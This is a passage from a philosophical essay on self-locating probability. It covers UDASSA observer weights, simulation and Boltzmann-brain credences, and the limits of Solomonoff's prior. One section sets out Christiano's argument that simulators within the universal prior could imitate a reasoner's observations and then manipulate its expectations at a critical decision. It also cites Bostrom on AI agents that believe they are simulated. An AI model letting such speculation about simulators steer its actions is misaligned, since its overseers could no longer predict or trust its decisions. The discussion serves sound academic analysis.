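### Finding the observer

Solomonoff's prior applies to a stream of observations but doesn't specify whose observations they are. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, extended it to that question on a mailing list in the late 1990s, though he has since rejected the idea. The extension is called UDASSA, from "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". In the usual version, a program first produces a whole world and then picks out one observer's experiences. If describing the world takes W bits and specifying the observer's "address" within it takes A bits, that observer's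 weight is 2^−(W + A).

This assumes that the shortest programs for our experiences divide into a world and an address. The assumption seems natural, since a few laws of physics plus a location could be much shorter than a list of everything a person sees, but nobody has proved it. An even shorter program might use the same bits to specify both the world and the address.

Addresses solve the problem of infinitely many observers by giving up equality. Suppose that the observers in a world are numbered from 1 and that a program finds each one by number. A standard code for whole numbers gives these weights:

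| Observers | Bits in each address | Share of each | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 to 7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8 to 15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

There are infinitely many groups, and their shares add up to exactly 1, as countable additivity requires. If this code applied separately to each of Morgan's legs, the probability that her left number was at least as large as her right would be 9/14, or about 64%. Reading either leg could raise or lower that probability, but the possible results would average out to the same figure.

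The address also limits how much a large population can raise a world's weight. However many observers a world contains, their combined weight is at most the world's weight, 2^−W. Under the self-indication assumption, a far-fetched world could always outweigh the ordinary one by containing enough people with Mara's evidence. Under this prior, adding people gains it at most the number of bits needed to find her in the ordinary world.

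### Simulated people and freak brains

Suppose a world contains one unsimulated woman in Mara's state and a million simulated ones. The probability that Mara is simulated depends on how long their addresses are.

| Extra bits needed to find each simulated woman | Mara's credence that she is simulated |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% |
| 20 | about 49% |
| 40 | about one in a million |

A simulated person's address could be longer or shorter than an unsimulated person's. A program could find an unsimulated person by giving a place and a time. For a simulated person, it would also have to specify how to read her experiences out of a computer's memory. That adds length, but a planet-sized computer might be much easier to find than one person in a room.

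The number of simulations may not matter in the way that Bostrom and Thomas assume. If a program has to specify which simulation a person is in, that takes about 20 bits for a million simulations and about 30 for a billion. The extra length would then offset the extra people, and the coding would produce a preference for the base level that grew with the number of simulations. But if addresses are positions in space, an unsimulated person may need as long an address as a simulated one, and the greater number of simulated people would again make being simulated more likely. Nobody knows which type of address is shorter.

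If addresses are positions, a person's weight can also depend on the hardware. Making a computer's parts two atoms thick instead of one doubles the number of positions from which the same signal can be read, so the computer's simulated inhabitants would count twice as much. The thickness of the parts seems like a poor reason for anyone to change their opinion about where they are.

Boltzmann brains get far less weight than ordinary observers under this method. In Carroll's long-lived universe, only about one second in e^(10^66) contains such a brain. If the late universe's weight is spread smoothly over time, the brains receive roughly that fraction of it. An ordinary observer lives within about 10^18 seconds of the Big Bang, and about a thousand bits would be enough to specify their place and time at the finest scale in current physics. This gives them a weight of about 2^−1000, which is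 vastly larger than e^(−10^66).

Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, consider such departures from equality in general. They find that a bias can avoid Boltzmann-brain scepticism but creates puzzles about deferring to known chances and about reflection, the principle that one's present credence should match the credence one expects to have later. Elga's coma case illustrates both puzzles. If Al's address gave him more weight than his duplicate, waking would raise his credence in heads above the coin's known chance, and he could predict this the night before.

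### Simulators inside the prior

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might put much of its weight on simulators. The prior includes every program, so it includes short ones that produce universes with simple laws and a great deal of computing power. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes. They could work out that reasoners elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that a short program might read its output from some easily found place in their universe. If they controlled that place, they could choose the program's output.

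They could then reproduce what such a reasoner has observed so far, so that their program remains a candidate explanation. When the reasoner faces an important decision, they could change the output to influence what it expects next. For a reasoner using the prior, this program would amount to the hypothesis that its observations come from simulators with an interest in what it does.

The argument also requires this program to be about as short as the honest one, or shorter. Suppose that describing our physics takes 300 bits and finding the reasoner's observations takes another 200. Describing the simulators' universe might take 250 bits, and locating their output in it another 50. They would still have to choose which reasoner to imitate, but they could limit the choice to the small fraction of locations in our universe where someone was using the prior to make an important decision. If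 that choice took 150 bits, their program would be 450 bits long and the honest program 500, so theirs would get 2^50 times the weight. These figures are invented, and the argument depends on whether the real ones are similar.

One reply is that simulators can't deceive a reasoner very often, because the reasoner rules out their program once its output differs from what the reasoner later observes. A single deception could still be serious if it were well timed, and other programs might deceive the reasoner later.

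Another reply is that no one can calculate the prior exactly. An actual reasoner would have to use an approximation, and the simulators inside its programs would have to predict that approximation with even less computing power. They might need to model reasoners whose own approximations contained still cruder simulators. It isn't clear whether this series of approximations converges, or whether the most deeply nested simulators could influence anything. So an argument about the exact prior may not apply to any reasoner that could exist.

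A third suggestion is to act as if one were unsimulated. If every reasoner did this, simulators could affect the reasoners they had created but could not influence one at the base level. This policy guides decisions but doesn't settle how confident the reasoner should be that it is simulated. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom remarked that an artificial agent might come to believe it was in a simulation. In his 2025 FAQ, he adds that considerations about simulation may affect what a superintelligence chooses to do.

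Christiano's argument doesn't rely on Mara's physics, so it avoids the objection that a simulated person's science may be false outside the simulation. But she can't estimate how many bits it takes to describe a universe of simulators, and an error of only 50 bits would make the odds wrong by a factor of about 10^15.

### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translator, so changing the language lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. A 100-bit translator could still change the relative weight of two hypotheses by an enormous factor.

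The usual defence is that the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. People who start with different languages will eventually make much the same predictions, provided that their observations come from a process a computer could run. This helps with Mara's lamp, but not with the question of whether she is simulated. Joe's map and Bertha's predict the same observations, so no evidence will change whatever preference Joe's language gives him between them.

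This problem resembles the one Weatherson raised about sumans. Program length seems to offer the formal test missing there, but a language with a short expression for "suman" would reverse the result. Dorr and Arntzenius answer a similar worry about distance by appealing to quantities that matter in physics. Almost any theory looks simple in a language made up for the purpose, and they think a reasonable person should ignore such languages. That may be enough to choose a language for describing worlds, but physics gives less guidance on how to describe the task of finding a person's experiences in a world.

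### A prior that nobody can calculate

The exact weight of Mara's observations depends on which programs eventually produce them. Turing's result about programs that never stop implies that no general method can identify all of these programs. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding up the weights of those that produce the observations. The total would rise towards the right answer, but nobody could tell how close it was.

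Using a computable approximation weakens the reply to the objection that the prior depends on the choice of language. The exact priors for different languages are guaranteed to lead to the same predictions, but approximations to them don't always converge in this way. So one can't simply use the exact prior to answer that objection and an approximation to answer the objection that the exact prior can't be computed. The prior also gives no weight to worlds whose physics no computer could run, because no program exists for them. Mara can't be certain from her science that the base level isn't such a world.

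### Is a short address a reason for belief?

There is a good case for some preference for simplicity. If Mara treated every possible sequence of ons and offs as equally likely, then even after watching the lamp alternate a million times, she would give a 50% chance to its being on next, because it is on next in half of the sequences that remain possible. Dorr and Arntzenius note more generally that priors without any bias typically prevent us from learning from experience. To learn, Mara must start by favouring some patterns over others, and regular ones are the obvious choice.

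This defends a preference for simple worlds, but not for observers who are easy to find. Two people in identical rooms numbered 1 and 2 would get the weights from the table, which make the first four times as likely as the second. Each should then be 80% confident of being in room 1, and think £80 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if they are. Together they would pay £160 and get back £100. Neither has learned anything that favours room 1, and the person in room 2 would be misled only because 2 takes more digits to write.

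In an infinite world, some people have to get more weight than others if the total is to be 1. But many sets of weights add up to 1, and nothing about the people themselves explains why any of them should get more. Mara could adopt UDASSA's weights to avoid Morgan's contradiction, but she would still need another reason to believe that someone with a short address was more likely to be her.
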